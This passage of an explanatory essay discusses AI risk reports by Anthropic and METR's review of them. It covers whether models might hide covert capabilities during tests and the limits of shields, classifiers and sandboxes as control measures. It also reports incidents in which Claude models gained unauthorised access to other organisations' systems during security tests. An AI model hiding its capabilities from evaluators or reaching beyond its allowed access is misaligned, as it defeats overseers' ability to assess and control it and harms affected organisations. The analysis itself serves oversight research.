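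In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its newer models as low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi explains that the 2026 report's individual claims would imply "very low", but that Anthropic chose "low" to allow for greater uncertainty.

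The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, since they do poorly on tests of hiding what they are doing, for example by reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Several later claims depend on this one. thezvi objects that a model with such capabilities might also hide them during the tests, although he finds some reassurance in the evidence from natural language autoencoders. Interpretability therefore has a supporting role in the argument, as a check on whether the test results can be trusted. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and more awareness of testing, than it suspects.

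METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

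Approval based on a model's limited capabilities becomes harder to justify as models become more capable, even if the evidence about alignment remains just as good. Anthropic's report already covers an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had shared other material as well, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the new review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

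Auditors with better access would still need judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify. Two careful auditors who read the same risk report may disagree about whether the risk is low, whereas they would get the same answer if they reran a compact proof.

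### Why language models lack a sound shield

A shield, which checks each action before a model takes it, could make up for weak evidence about the model, but open-ended text usually has no safety property that a shield could check. The same paragraph about a poison may help a nurse or a murderer, and no formula applied to the text can distinguish the two cases. If a shield did block an output, refusing to answer would be an easy fallback.

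When a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, a shield would also need an accurate model of everything those tools can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A shield built on the assumption that Claude was in a simulation would have predicted that each attack would hit only a simulated target and allowed it.

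Anthropic found the incidents afterwards by searching its records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some others that also had internet access. A later search covered 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Such a search can reveal a fault and lead to a fix, but it can't undo an intrusion. Stopping a model partway through a task can also be unsafe. For example, interrupting a model while it moves a hospital's records to a new database could leave both copies incomplete.

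Anthropic's August risk report also lists measures that can block actions, including classifiers and also sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. A classifier is a learned model and can miss a dangerous action. A sandbox can enforce a precise rule, such as "no connections to outside computers", even if nobody understands the model. If the sandbox in the security tests had worked as intended, it would have prevented all four incidents. But the same rule would make the model useless for any job that requires the internet.
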